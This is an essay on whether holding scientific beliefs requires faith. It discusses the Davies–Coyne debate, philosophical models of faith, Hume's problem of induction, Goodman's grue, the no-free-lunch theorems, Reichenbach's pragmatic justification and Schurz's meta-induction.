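# Does Holding a Scientific Belief Require Faith? Induction, Falsifiability and Calibrated Confidence

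## What does the question mean, and what is faith?

A scientific belief is a claim about the natural world that someone accepts as true, normally because observation and experiment support it. One example is that penicillin kills streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. Some religious writers and some scientists argue that such beliefs require faith because they rest on unproven assumptions, such as the regularity of nature or the reliability of experts. Others answer that scientists base their beliefs on evidence and give them up when the evidence goes against them. "Faith" has several meanings, and the two sides often use different ones.

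### The quarrel between Davies and his critics

On 24 November 2007 the New York Times published *Taking Science on Faith*, an opinion piece by the physicist Paul Davies. Davies disputes the usual contrast between scientists, who test their hypotheses, and religious people, who count belief without evidence as a virtue. He argues that all science proceeds on the assumption that nature has a rational and intelligible order. Physicists who probe matter at a smaller scale, he says, expect to find more mathematical order there. They also have to believe that the laws will hold, so that heat won't start flowing from cold to hot tomorrow.

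He then asks where the laws come from. His colleagues' favourite answer was that there is no reason, "they just are". Davies thinks this makes a mockery of science, because every explanation leads back to laws that are themselves unexplained. The multiverse, a hypothetical vast collection of universes with different laws, doesn't help, because whatever mechanism produces the universes needs laws of its own. He concludes that religion and science are both "founded on faith", by which he means belief in something outside the universe that stays unexplained, whether God or a set of laws.

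There are two independent complaints here. The first is that scientists assume nature will go on being regular, and the second is that they cannot explain why it is regular. Sailors could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton explained the connection, and it would be odd to call their confidence faith merely because they lacked the explanation. Davies later emphasized the second complaint. He told Dennis Overbye, who covered the dispute in *Laws of Nature, Source Unknown* (2007), that critics had misunderstood him, and that he had meant to challenge the conventional view of where laws come from, not their existence. That is a more modest thesis than the passage about heat suggests.

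Overbye reports that the most common reply was that scientists don't take order in nature for granted. People have tested it by observation and experiment for more than 2,000 years, and research continues to test it. Steven Novella, writing for The NESS (2007), a sceptics' society, described the history of science as a kind of experiment on whether the world is knowable, with results that so far strongly favour the hypothesis that it is. The physicist Sean Carroll addressed the unexplained laws in *Turtles Much of the Way Down*, on his blog Preposterous Universe. He argued that it makes sense to ask why a car won't start because the car is part of a larger system of causes, whereas the universe is not part of anything larger. He treats the claim that explanations stop at the fundamental laws as a simple hypothesis that fits all the data, to be kept until it no longer fits.

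The physicist Chad Orzel, who also did not side with Davies, saw a problem with the appeal to testing. If an experiment goes wrong, physicists can switch to a different orderly model, so it is hard to see which single experiment could disprove order itself. It is hard even to picture a universe without rational order. Orzel supposed that a large accumulation of evidence might count against it, but he could not say what evidence. This seems right, though a dish of bacteria can refute the claim that penicillin kills streptococcus, even if it cannot refute the claim that nature has some order or other. Orzel still would not call the assumption of order faith, because he thought that doing so defines faith so broadly that it means almost nothing.

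Six years after Davies's article, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne answered such arguments in *No faith in science*, an essay for the magazine Slate. He compares four sentences. In three of them, a Christian, a Jew and a Muslim state what their faith promises. In the other, someone with strep throat has "faith that this penicillin will clear it up". Coyne says the religious sentences use faith as the philosopher Walter Kaufmann defined it, to mean an intense and usually confident belief whose evidence is too weak "to command assent from every reasonable person". The patient's faith is confidence earned by scientific tests and repeated, documented experience. Coyne calls treating the two as the same "a word trick". He writes that the order Davies describes in nature is "not an assumption but an observation", and that physicists would adjust their theories or drop some if the speed of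 light turned out to vary from place to place. He also argues that reason is a tool people keep because it has produced antibiotics and computers.

Coyne's reply also has weaknesses. In a comment on *My piece in Slate* (2013), the post on his blog Why Evolution Is True that announced the essay, one sympathetic reader pointed out that nobody observes the uniformity of nature. People observe only particular things behaving in particular ways, and David Hume's argument about induction applies because all those observations are of the past. Kaufmann's definition also covers more than Coyne wants it to. By that standard, a physicist has faith if she is sure of one interpretation of quantum mechanics while equally reasonable colleagues reject it. And many believers would not recognise themselves in the definition. In *John Lennox Busts a Myth About Religion, Faith and Science*, published by Solas,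 the Christian apologist John Lennox argues that faith in Christ rests on evidence, and cites the Gospel of John, which presents a record of events as grounds for belief.

### Belief, evidence and the chance of error

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Belief in this sense is all or nothing, but confidence comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and treat it as a probability, from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A patient with a credence of 0.9 that the tablets will work thinks they are nine times as likely to work as not.

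Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, as distinct from what makes it pleasant or useful to believe. Dead bacteria in a culture dish are evidence about penicillin, but a patient's longing to be well is not, however strongly it inclines her to believe the drug will work. Evidence can lead to a conclusion by deduction or by induction. In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If every streptococcus is a bacterium and this is a streptococcus, then this is a bacterium. Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, penicillin has killed the streptococcus in one dish after another, so it will kill the streptococcus in this throat. Here the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Nearly everything of interest in empirical science involves an inductive step.

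Evidentialism is the view that one should believe a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford made this a moral duty. In the modern version, set out in *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985), the quality of a person's evidence determines whether they are justified in believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgement. How much support is enough remains open. One standard answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*, is that the evidence must make the claim more likely true than not, and that knowledge requires stronger support.

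Two details of evidentialism bear on science. First, the evidence has to be the believer's own, so a laboratory result that a patient has never heard of does not justify her belief. Second, the belief has to be based on that evidence. If a man has read all the trials but believes penicillin works because he cannot bear the thought of staying ill, an evidentialist will say that he has a good reason for his belief but does not hold it for that reason.

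Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be justified, or even known, although it might turn out false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* warns against inferring that scientific theories must be false because they are fallible. Most philosophers who study knowledge are fallibilists, and most of them also think that people know a great deal. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, argues that scientific knowledge is provisional but still available. In *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), the philosopher of science John Norton traces the risk of error to induction itself, so that even an investigator with perfect eyesight and a perfect memory could be wrong. He argues that this risk does not reduce the authority of well-supported science.

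One popular argument is ambiguous about what counts as a leap of faith. The Christian editor Trevin Wax wrote in 2013 that evidence leads only to a point, after which people draw conclusions, and that science therefore also calls for a leap of faith. Coyne quotes and disputes him in *New York Times hosts a superfluous debate on evolution vs creationism* (2013). Inductive evidence does always fall short of certainty. But if the evidence makes a claim 98% probable, someone whose credence is 0.98 goes no further than the evidence, and only raising it to 1 would clearly be a leap. Wax needs to show either that scientists raise their credence beyond the evidence in this way, or that holding a belief with less than certainty is already a leap.

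### What philosophers mean by faith

Carroll began his reply to Davies by doubting that science and religion both rely on "faith" under any useful definition of the word. Philosophers have offered many definitions, mostly with belief in God in mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* groups them into models.

One model treats faith as a kind of knowledge. John Calvin defined it as "a firm and certain knowledge" of God's benevolence, and the contemporary philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that people have a special faculty which, if God exists, gives them true beliefs about him without any argument. A simpler model defines faith as a firm belief with religious content. On this model, a firm belief in a scientific theory differs from faith only in its content, and the believer's state of mind could be exactly the same in both cases. Neither Davies nor Coyne would welcome the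 implication that science is free of faith only because its subject is not religious.

Elizabeth Jackson's *Faith*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a reason to think that faith requires more than firm belief. Someone may firmly believe that there is a global pandemic, but nobody has faith that there is one, because faith involves wanting the thing to be true, or at least valuing it. By that test, a patient with a sore throat can have faith in penicillin, but a laboratory technician who doesn't care whether it works cannot. Critics object that a believer may hold on faith that there are people in hell while wishing there were not.

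Other philosophers understand faith mainly as trust. The Greek word *pistis*, which English Bibles translate as "faith", has the root meaning "trust", and believing in God seems to involve more than believing that God exists. To trust someone is to depend partly on them. On the venture model, the believer commits herself in practice to a claim that the evidence does not settle. William James defended such ventures under certain conditions, and the philosopher John Bishop has built a detailed account on James's. Most defenders let faith go beyond the evidence but not against it. Sources disagree about whether any notable thinker has defended belief against the evidence. Jackson reads Kierkegaard as praising faith for its absurdity, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no significant theist philosopher who favoured such belief and suggests a milder reading of Kierkegaard.

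On some accounts of faith as a venture, faith doesn't require belief. The theologian F. R. Tennant took faith to mean treating unseen and hoped-for things as if they were real and acting accordingly, and he thought scientists do this with their theoretical objects. Overbye ends his article with a similar example, a bridge player who could make his contract only if his opponents' cards were distributed in a certain way, so he played as if they were, and won. Overbye suggests that scientists likewise act as if the universe were comprehensible. The difference from religious faith, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that scientists count their objects as real only once the tests succeed.

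Finally, some identify faith with hope, which requires far less confidence than faith does on the other models. Someone can hope for a dry picnic despite a 95% chance of rain, but it would be strange to have faith that it will be dry.

### Five senses and one claim about penicillin

"Faith" has five senses in these models and in the public dispute. For the claim that penicillin kills streptococcus, the senses differ considerably in whom they count as having faith.

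1. Belief beyond the evidence. A patient has faith in this sense if her credence is 0.99 when what she knows supports only 0.8. A microbiologist who has read the trials may hold the same 0.99 without any faith, since the sense concerns the gap between confidence and support, and high confidence alone does not open one.

2. Resistance to counter-evidence. What counts here is how the believer would react if streptococcus kept growing in a dish full of penicillin. This is not a fanciful case, because bacteria do evolve resistance. One reader of Coyne's blog objected to his example on that very ground, and another answered from a Johns Hopkins guide that all group A streptococci were susceptible. A person with this kind of faith would have no use for the guide. He would blame the dish, and then the next dish.

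3. Trust in a person or institution. Most people who take penicillin have never seen it kill anything. They rely on a doctor, who relies on others. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that to have faith that something is so is to believe someone that it is so, and on her account the patient has faith where a researcher who ran the experiment herself has much less need of it.

4. An assumption that cannot be proved. Whoever expects the next infection to respond as earlier ones did assumes that the chemistry of penicillin will not change overnight. An article in the religious journal First Things, *The Laws of Nature*, sides with Davies here and cites Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, for the view that to believe anything one must have faith in something that logic cannot fully prove. If so, the patient, the researcher and the plumber all have this faith, and so does the sceptic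 who doubts the drug because it failed last time.

5. Commitment to act without looking for more evidence. The philosopher Lara Buchak makes this central to faith. A patient who swallows the tablets without asking for a throat culture first has it, at least in a small way. A scientist surveying hospitals for resistant strains lacks it, though her credence that penicillin works may be higher than his.

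Whether someone has faith in penicillin therefore depends on which of these senses is meant, and the same person can have it in some senses while lacking it in others. A patient who takes her doctor's word that penicillin works, but only as confidently as the doctor's record warrants, trusts a person without believing beyond her evidence. A bacteriologist who has watched penicillin kill a thousand cultures and now dismisses every contrary result doesn't need anyone's word, but still resists counter-evidence.

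Much of the exchange between Davies and Coyne goes wrong at this point. Davies's complaint about order concerns an assumption that nobody can prove, while Coyne denies that scientists believe without good evidence, so they could both be right. But the force of Davies's article comes from its opening contrast, in which faith means belief without evidence. To show that scientists have faith in that sense, he also needs the premise that anyone who relies on an unprovable assumption believes more than the evidence supports. Whether that premise is true depends on what, if anything, supports the assumption that nature will stay regular.

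## Can we prove that nature will stay regular?

The best-known argument that nobody can prove nature will stay regular comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He first published it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and reworked it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* in 1748. In the *Enquiry*, he hoped that his doubts would help to destroy "implicit faith and security", which he thought ruinous to reasoning, so he was not trying to make room for faith.

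### Hume and the next loaf of bread

The bread a person has eaten so far has nourished him, and he expects the next loaf to do the same. He cannot infer this from its colour or weight. Hume says that Adam, however good his reasoning, could not have worked out from the look of water that it would drown him. People learn what bread does by eating it, but they learn only about the loaves they ate. Hume wants to know what basis they have for expecting the same of the next one.

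In *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henderson lays out Hume's answer as a chain of premises. The first is that every argument is either what Hume calls demonstrative or what he calls probable. Scholars disagree about where he draws the line, but on the reading Henderson adopts, a demonstrative argument is a priori, meaning that it reaches its conclusion from its premises without appealing to observation, as a proof in geometry does. A probable argument relies on experience.

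The next premise is that the inference about bread presupposes the uniformity principle, the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Someone who doubts the principle can agree that every loaf observed so far was nourishing and still have no view about tomorrow's. The principle also covers the past and present, since a loaf eaten a thousand years ago and a loaf in another town are unobserved cases too.

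Hume argues that no a priori argument can establish that nature will stay regular. His premise is that a demonstrative argument can establish only what it would be a contradiction to deny. It is a contradiction to deny that a triangle has three sides, but not to deny that nature will stay regular. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire, and trees that flower in December and wither in June. As far as anyone knows, these things are false, but they are coherent, so logic alone cannot rule them out. This shows that nobody can demonstrate that the next loaf of bread will nourish us. It leaves open whether somebody could demonstrate that the loaf probably will, and several philosophers have tried.

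That leaves experience, which is where most people would start. Nature has been regular every day so far, and Coyne and Novella both relied on this record in their replies to Davies. But the record supports a conclusion about tomorrow only if we assume that tomorrow will resemble the days before it, which is the uniformity principle again. The argument assumes what it is meant to prove, which Hume calls "going in a circle". He adds that bread could lose its hidden power to nourish without looking any different. He points out that some things do change in this way, and asks why everything couldn't.

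If neither kind of argument is available, there is no argument for the uniformity principle, so no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to the next one. Scepticism follows if we add a last premise, that an inference is not justified without such a chain of reasoning.

Denying that people rely on a sweeping principle of uniformity does not help much. As Henderson notes, a sceptic can leave the principle out and ask directly for the argument that the next loaf will nourish us because past loaves did. The next loaf could poison someone without contradiction, and an argument from experience still has to get from observed cases to an unobserved one.

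### Custom, and what Hume concluded

People often confuse the argument's two conclusions. One is that no reasoning leads anybody from the fact that bread has nourished people in the past to the expectation that it will in the future. The other is that nobody is justified in expecting the next loaf to nourish.

Hume plainly held the first. A child who burns a finger on a candle avoids candles afterwards. If someone claims that a subtle argument led the child to do so, Hume asks to hear it, and points out that infants can't be using an argument too subtle for philosophers to find. This is good evidence about how children come to avoid candles, but it doesn't show whether they are right to, since there might be an excellent argument for it that no child has thought of.

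Hume argues that custom, or habit, leads us to expect nature to stay regular. When people have seen flame and heat together often enough, the sight of a flame makes them expect heat. He thinks only habit can explain why repetition matters. We can draw the same conclusion by reasoning from one circle as from every circle in the universe, but nobody who has seen only one body move after being struck concludes that all bodies will. He also considers the expectation involuntary, like love for someone who has been kind to us, and calls it a natural instinct that reasoning can neither produce nor prevent.

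Custom explains why people expect bread to nourish them, but explaining a belief does not justify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes how Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper later separated the question of why people hold a belief from the question of whether it is justified. Popper borrowed Russell's example of a person whose mental habits do not follow induction. If the only support for induction is that human minds work that way, this person is unusual, but nobody can explain what is irrational about him.

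Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, traces the dispute over whether Hume thought inductive beliefs were unjustified. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers read him as a destructive sceptic. Barry Stroud summed up the conclusion they attributed to Hume by saying that all possible beliefs about the unobserved are "tied for last place" in reasonableness. Antony Flew and David Stove thought Hume reached it by assuming that an inference is justified only if logic guarantees it. On that reading, his advice to proportion belief to evidence makes no sense, and Flew had to accuse him of "flagrant and embarrassing" inconsistency. The *Treatise* even contains eight rules for telling real causes from apparent ones, which Hume would have had little reason to write if he thought all conclusions about the unobserved were equally unreasonable.

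In 1975 Tom Beauchamp and Thomas Mappes proposed that Hume was attacking the idea that only deduction counts as reason, by showing how little anyone could believe if it were true. Don Garrett and David Owen later argued that Hume was making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not cause inductive beliefs, and was saying nothing about their merit. Millican objects that Hume goes through the possible supports for the uniformity principle and rejects each in turn, and it is hard to see why he would do this if he only wanted to know what causes people's beliefs.

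Millican thinks the argument really is sceptical but its outcome is not. On his reading, Hume shows that induction has no independent rational warrant, but does not conclude that people should stop using it, because he regards the demand for such a warrant as a prejudice. This reading seems to fit the text best. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that he is "quite satisfied" as an agent, but that as a philosopher he wants to know what the inference rests on. The economist J. M. Keynes, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, made a similar point in 1921 when he said that Hume had not shown that inductive methods were false, only that nobody had ever established their validity.

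### Resemblance in which respects?

A proof that the future will resemble the past would be less useful than it sounds, because the future could resemble the past in many incompatible ways. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1954 with an invented colour word, "grue". The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has.

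Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and all were green. An object is "grue" if it is green and was observed before now, or if it is blue and was not observed before now. All thousand emeralds were therefore also grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one found will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, though no stone will have changed colour. Both generalizations have a thousand instances and no exceptions, and both project an unbroken pattern into the future. The University of Notre Dame concludes that instances do not confirm every generalization they fit.

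Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) answers the objection that "grue" is a cheat because its definition, unlike that of "green", mentions a time. The companion word "bleen" describes things that are blue and observed before the time in question, or green and not observed before it. Someone brought up on these two words could define "green" as "grue and observed before then, or bleen and not observed before then". To that person, our words are the ones whose definitions mention a time.

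The two vocabularies can still seem unequal. A jeweller can see that a stone is green without knowing whether anyone has looked at it before, but can't tell just by looking that it is grue. Perhaps this is a good reason to prefer green, and so to think that some properties are better guides than others, but it doesn't come from the uniformity principle.

The odd-looking pattern is sometimes the right one. A microbiologist might test a species of bacterium for years and find every strain susceptible to penicillin. She could project "susceptible", or she could project "susceptible if tested early, resistant if tested late". For several species, the second pattern turned out to be closer to the truth, because doctors used a lot of penicillin and the bacteria evolved resistance. She could have anticipated this from her knowledge of evolution, but not from a rule that the future resembles the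 past.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists reached a similar result in the 1990s. In the no-free-lunch theorems, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, under certain assumptions, no method of learning from data is better in general than any other.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tried six kinds, and none was tasty. Each of the remaining two is either tasty or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives the number of correct predictions, out of two, for three ways of betting.

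| The two untried kinds | Bet with the past: neither is tasty | Bet against the past: both are tasty | Split the bet: only the second is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every rule gets an average of one prediction out of two right across the possible continuations. A rule that predicts two good bowls after six bad ones does exactly as well as a rule that predicts two more bad ones. With any number of untried cases, every rule still averages half right, because each prediction is correct in half of the possible continuations.

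The trouble is the averaging. It gives each continuation the same weight, as if all were equally probable, and this amounts to assuming that whatever has happened so far, the next outcome is a coin toss. After a thousand bad bowls, the chance of a good one would still be one half. This may look like a modest way of admitting ignorance, but it is a drastic opinion about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who said that it describes a "random universe, in which learning is impossible". If the past carries no information about the future, then of course no method of using the past beats any other. (Confusingly, the mathematical name for this assumption is a uniform distribution, though it describes a world in which nature is not uniform in Hume's sense at all.)

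Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one method must show that the real world favours it, and that until they do, they have no formal justification for their preference. He never claimed that all methods do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert introduced the equal weights, so he must defend them, and he hasn't. That seems right as a reply to the claim that all methods are equally good. But a follower of Hume needs only the much weaker claim that logic does not rule out the world being a series of coin tosses.

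Some versions of the theorem don't use averaging. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers a learner who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and guesses each digit before it appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. Any method of guessing fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on. Once a method has stopped making mistakes, its own guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so it can succeed on at most one sequence for each finite string of opening digits. There are only as many such strings as there are whole numbers, but vastly more endless sequences. No method is best, either, because each has what Belot calls an evil twin, a method that succeeds only where the first one fails, such as one that always makes the opposite guess.

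Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any rule that goes from data alone to conclusions must have a built-in bias, which suits it to some worlds and not others, so in some situations it will fail while another rule succeeds. They compare this to Hume's premise that a change in the course of nature is no contradiction. But they reject the inference that all methods therefore lack justification. They point out that many standard learning methods take as input both the data and a model, which specifies what sort of pattern to look for. Mathematicians can then prove that the method will do well if the model is right.

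In the oatmeal example, suppose the two untried kinds are both hot, and the eater knows that only temperature affects the taste. She has already tried the other two hot kinds and disliked both, so she will dislike these too. That rules out three rows of the table. In the remaining row, betting with the past scores two out of two and betting against it scores zero.

She presumably learned from other breakfasts that only temperature matters, so this knowledge rests on another induction with assumptions of its own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit this, and draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that Hume was entitled to say that every induction needs some assumption, but not that there is one assumption which every induction needs. (Everyone has a mother, but no one woman is the mother of everyone.) If Sober is right, science rests on many small claims, about oatmeal, bacteria and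 so on, which people can question separately, rather than on a single principle about the universe. Tracing the support for these claims back leads to an endless regress instead of a circle, which may be an improvement but does not prove that nature will stay regular.

### Is it faith?

In 2006 a visitor to the website AskPhilosophers asked whether the problem of induction means that people need faith to believe in the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Peter Lipton replied that nobody had yet fully answered Hume. If Hume's argument is sound, he said, relying on induction does seem to be a matter of faith, meaning "something we believe though we can have no good reason for it" (Lipton 2006). But he thought that a method's past success could give some reason to trust it, at least for people who already use induction.

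If Hume is right, relying on induction involves faith in the sense of assuming something that cannot be proved. It does not involve resisting counter-evidence. Someone who falls ill after eating a loaf will avoid that baker, and he needs induction to do so, because without it he would have no reason to expect the next loaf to be bad too. Relying on induction also doesn't require trusting a person or agreeing to stop looking for evidence. It is hardly a venture either, if custom works as Hume describes, since nobody decides to expect heat from a flame. Everyone has this faith, and a monk relies on the uniformity of nature as much as a chemist does, so it cannot distinguish a religious outlook from a scientific one or make them alike in any interesting way.

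The phrase "no good reason" goes further, because it implies that past observations don't support any claim about the unobserved. If that were true, any confidence in such a claim would exceed the evidence. A microbiologist who has read the trials would have no better grounds for believing in penicillin than a patient who believes in it because she can't bear to be ill. Davies needs something like this conclusion to get from an unprovable assumption to belief without evidence. But Hume's argument reaches it only by using its last premise, that an inference is unjustified unless a chain of reasoning supports it. On Millican's reading, Hume himself did not think people should give up induction because it lacks such support.

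## Is there good reason to rely on induction without such a proof?

In 1948 Bertrand Russell proposed that inductive reasoning rests on five postulates that science has to take for granted. Henderson quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's complaint that admitting postulates nobody can justify is "tantamount to making scientific method a matter of faith". Some philosophers argue instead that induction is the best method available, whether or not it succeeds, and others that Hume was wrong to demand a proof.

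### Reichenbach's bet

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted Hume's argument, and in 1938 he looked for a justification weaker than a proof. He imagined a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but does know that nothing else could. The patient has a good reason to have the operation even without any reason to think he will live.

Reichenbach's rule is that one should expect the proportion of cases with some feature to stay about the same as more cases come in. If penicillin cured 900 of the first 1,000 patients, then by this rule one should expect it to cure about 90% in the long run. As cases accumulate, the observed proportion may settle towards a fixed value, called its limit. If it does, estimates made by the rule will eventually get as close to the limit as anyone could ask and stay that close, because each estimate is just the proportion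 observed so far. If there is no limit, no rule can find one.

The frequency of an event may never settle on a limit. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz gives the example of a sequence with one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The proportion of 1s swings between a third and about two thirds for ever. Reichenbach does not need to rule this out, because he claims only that following his rule will lead to the limit if there is one.

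But infinitely many other rules also find the limit whenever there is one. One such rule is to expect no cures until a million patients have taken penicillin, and to follow Reichenbach's rule after that. It still finds the limit, because a million bad estimates make no difference to an endless series. After 900 cures in 1,000 cases, rules of this kind allow any prediction from 0% to 100%. Reichenbach answered that his own rule was easier to handle and carried the smallest risk. Being easier to handle is a matter of convenience. To claim the smallest risk, he needed some reason to expect the next few cases to go one way rather than another, and he had agreed to do without such a reason.

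Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which methods reach the truth, narrows the choice of method by requiring more than eventual success. Henderson describes a 1999 result by Oliver Schulte, who looked for methods that reach the truth efficiently and with the fewest changes of mind. Suppose someone examines emeralds one at a time to find out whether they are all green or turn up blue from some date onwards. If she says "all green" until she sees a blue one, she will change her mind at most once. If she says that the blue ones start tomorrow, and tomorrow's is green, she will eventually have to switch to "all green", and she may have to switch again if a blue one appears later. This is a reason to prefer "all green", but not to think it true.

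Reichenbach also compared the inductive reasoner to a man on an unexplored sea who might as well cast his net, since he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't. The philosopher Marc Lange objected that this advice assumes casting the net has no downside. An operation, for example, can kill a patient who would otherwise have lived another year.

Reichenbach's approach requires very little belief because he treats an estimate as a posit, a statement that people act on as if it were true, much as a gambler backs a horse. A scientist who only posited that penicillin works would not believe anything beyond her evidence. She would be making the kind of venture that Tennant thought scientists and believers both make, but she would keep looking for evidence because the rule requires her to revise her estimate after every case. However, most scientists do believe that penicillin works, and Reichenbach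 gives them no reason to believe it.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

Critics asked Reichenbach about a soothsayer who predicts better than any inductive rule. He replied that people could discover her talent by induction from her record. Schurz has developed this reply into his own argument, which Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* describes as a refinement of Reichenbach's.

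Meta-induction applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. Suppose that every evening ten forecasters each give a probability of rain for the next day. A forecaster who says 0.8 loses 0.2 points if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry. The meta-inductivist has no theory of the weather. She predicts a weighted average of the ten forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters who have lost fewer points so far.

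She can't rely on copying the forecaster with the best record so far. Suppose there are two forecasters, and each day the one she copies is wrong and the other is right. The lead keeps switching between them, so each forecaster is right half the time, but she is wrong every day.

Instead she gives every forecaster a weight of 1 at the start. After each round she multiplies the weight by e^(−η × loss), where e is about 2.718 and η (eta) is a small positive number that determines how heavily errors count. For ten forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the best value of η is about 0.043, so a completely wrong forecast reduces a forecaster's weight by about 4%. A forecaster 100 points behind the leader has little more than 1% of the leader's weight.

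To see why this works, consider the total weight of all ten. On a day when her average is badly wrong, much of the weight must have been with forecasters who were badly wrong, and they lose some of it, so the total shrinks. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best forecaster, which shrinks only when he makes errors himself. She therefore cannot go on doing much worse than he does. For m forecasters and n rounds, her total loss exceeds his by at most

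ln(m)/η + ηn/8,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best choice of η turns this into √(n × ln(m)/2). With 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, that comes to 107 points in all, or about 0.011 per round on a scale from 0 to 1.

She has to know the number of rounds in advance to choose the η that gives that figure. Schurz's version adjusts η along the way, and his bound on the average excess, 1.77 × √(ln(m)/n), gives 0.027. In both versions the excess shrinks towards zero slowly, and Schurz's bound is still 0.27 after 100 rounds.

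The proof assumes nothing about the weather and holds even if one forecaster is clairvoyant or another is trying to deceive her. But it shows only how well she does relative to the forecasters she has. If the best of the ten has an average loss of 0.5, which anyone can achieve by saying "0.5" every evening, her average loss could be 0.511. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, accepts that in a world hostile to induction it may be only the "best of a bad lot".

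So far this justifies a way of combining forecasts, but not expecting bread to nourish. Schurz adds a second step based on experience. Inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals, so the meta-inductivist gives them most of the weight and predicts as they do. Schurz argues that this avoids Hume's circle because a theorem now justifies trusting past success. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) extends the account from single predictions to general claims.

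Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, examines this second step and finds no convincing argument for it. One difficulty is that the theorem concerns averages over many rounds and is compatible with any result in the next one. Another comes from Goodman's "grue". A forecaster who has agreed with the inductive methods until today, but is about to predict the opposite, has the same record as they do and so gets the same weight. Schurz answers that nobody has used such a method, and that a meta-inductivist can do as well as these switchers in the long run if they switch rarely enough. This is a fair answer about the long run, but it doesn't justify relying on induction for the next prediction.

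In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert, who helped to discover those theorems, accepts the mathematics of meta-induction but disputes its importance. He calls the guarantees "quite weak when applied to actual scientific practice", because scientists do not revise their theories after every observation and consider only a few theories at once. The first reason is a good one, but the second is odd, because the bound gets tighter with fewer methods, though a small collection of methods may well contain none worth following.

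Wolpert also denies that his theorems depend on treating every sequence of events as equally probable, as Schurz had said they do. He argues that, loosely speaking, as many of the possible assignments of probabilities to sequences favour one method as favour another. Schurz replies that counting all the assignments equally reintroduces the assumption, because averaging over them makes every sequence equally probable. He seems to be right, but Wolpert can say that he is only counting possibilities, and the count is enough to show that logic alone favours neither method.

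This leaves little that anyone could call faith. The meta-inductivist does not assume that nature is regular or that any of her forecasters is good, and she does not favour science from the start. As *The Impact of Meta-Induction* points out, millions of people trust predictions based on clairvoyance or on intuition guided by God, and a prophet can join the forecasters on the same terms as a meteorologist. In the Book of Numbers, God himself appeals to a record when he complains that the Israelites don't believe in him despite all the signs he has given them. Schurz thinks the record of prophecy is poor, but that is a judgement about evidence, and a good enough prophet could overturn it.

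### Do most samples resemble their population?

Donald Williams argued in 1947 that we can use arithmetic to justify induction, which Hume thought no reasoning could do, and David Stove later developed the argument. Suppose penicillin would cure some unknown proportion of a million throat infections. Whatever that proportion is, more than 99% of all possible samples of 3,000 infections match it to within three percentage points. This mathematical fact doesn't depend on how nature behaves. Williams infers that any sample a doctor happens to have very probably matches too. If penicillin cured 90% of her 3,000 patients, it would probably cure between 87% and 93% of the million.

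Williams relies on a principle called the statistical syllogism. If 90% of rabbits are white, and all anyone knows about an animal is that it is a rabbit, the probability that it is white is 90%. Williams applies the same reasoning to samples. Most samples match their population, so any given sample probably does too.

But suppose that half of the million infections have not happened yet. Then nearly all possible samples of 3,000 include future infections, so the doctor could not have drawn them. Her sample is one of the tiny minority that contain only past cases. Scott Campbell and James Franklin, who defend the argument, reply that she doesn't need to know that her sample is random, only to have no reason to think it unrepresentative. That her cases came early, they argue, is not by itself such a reason.

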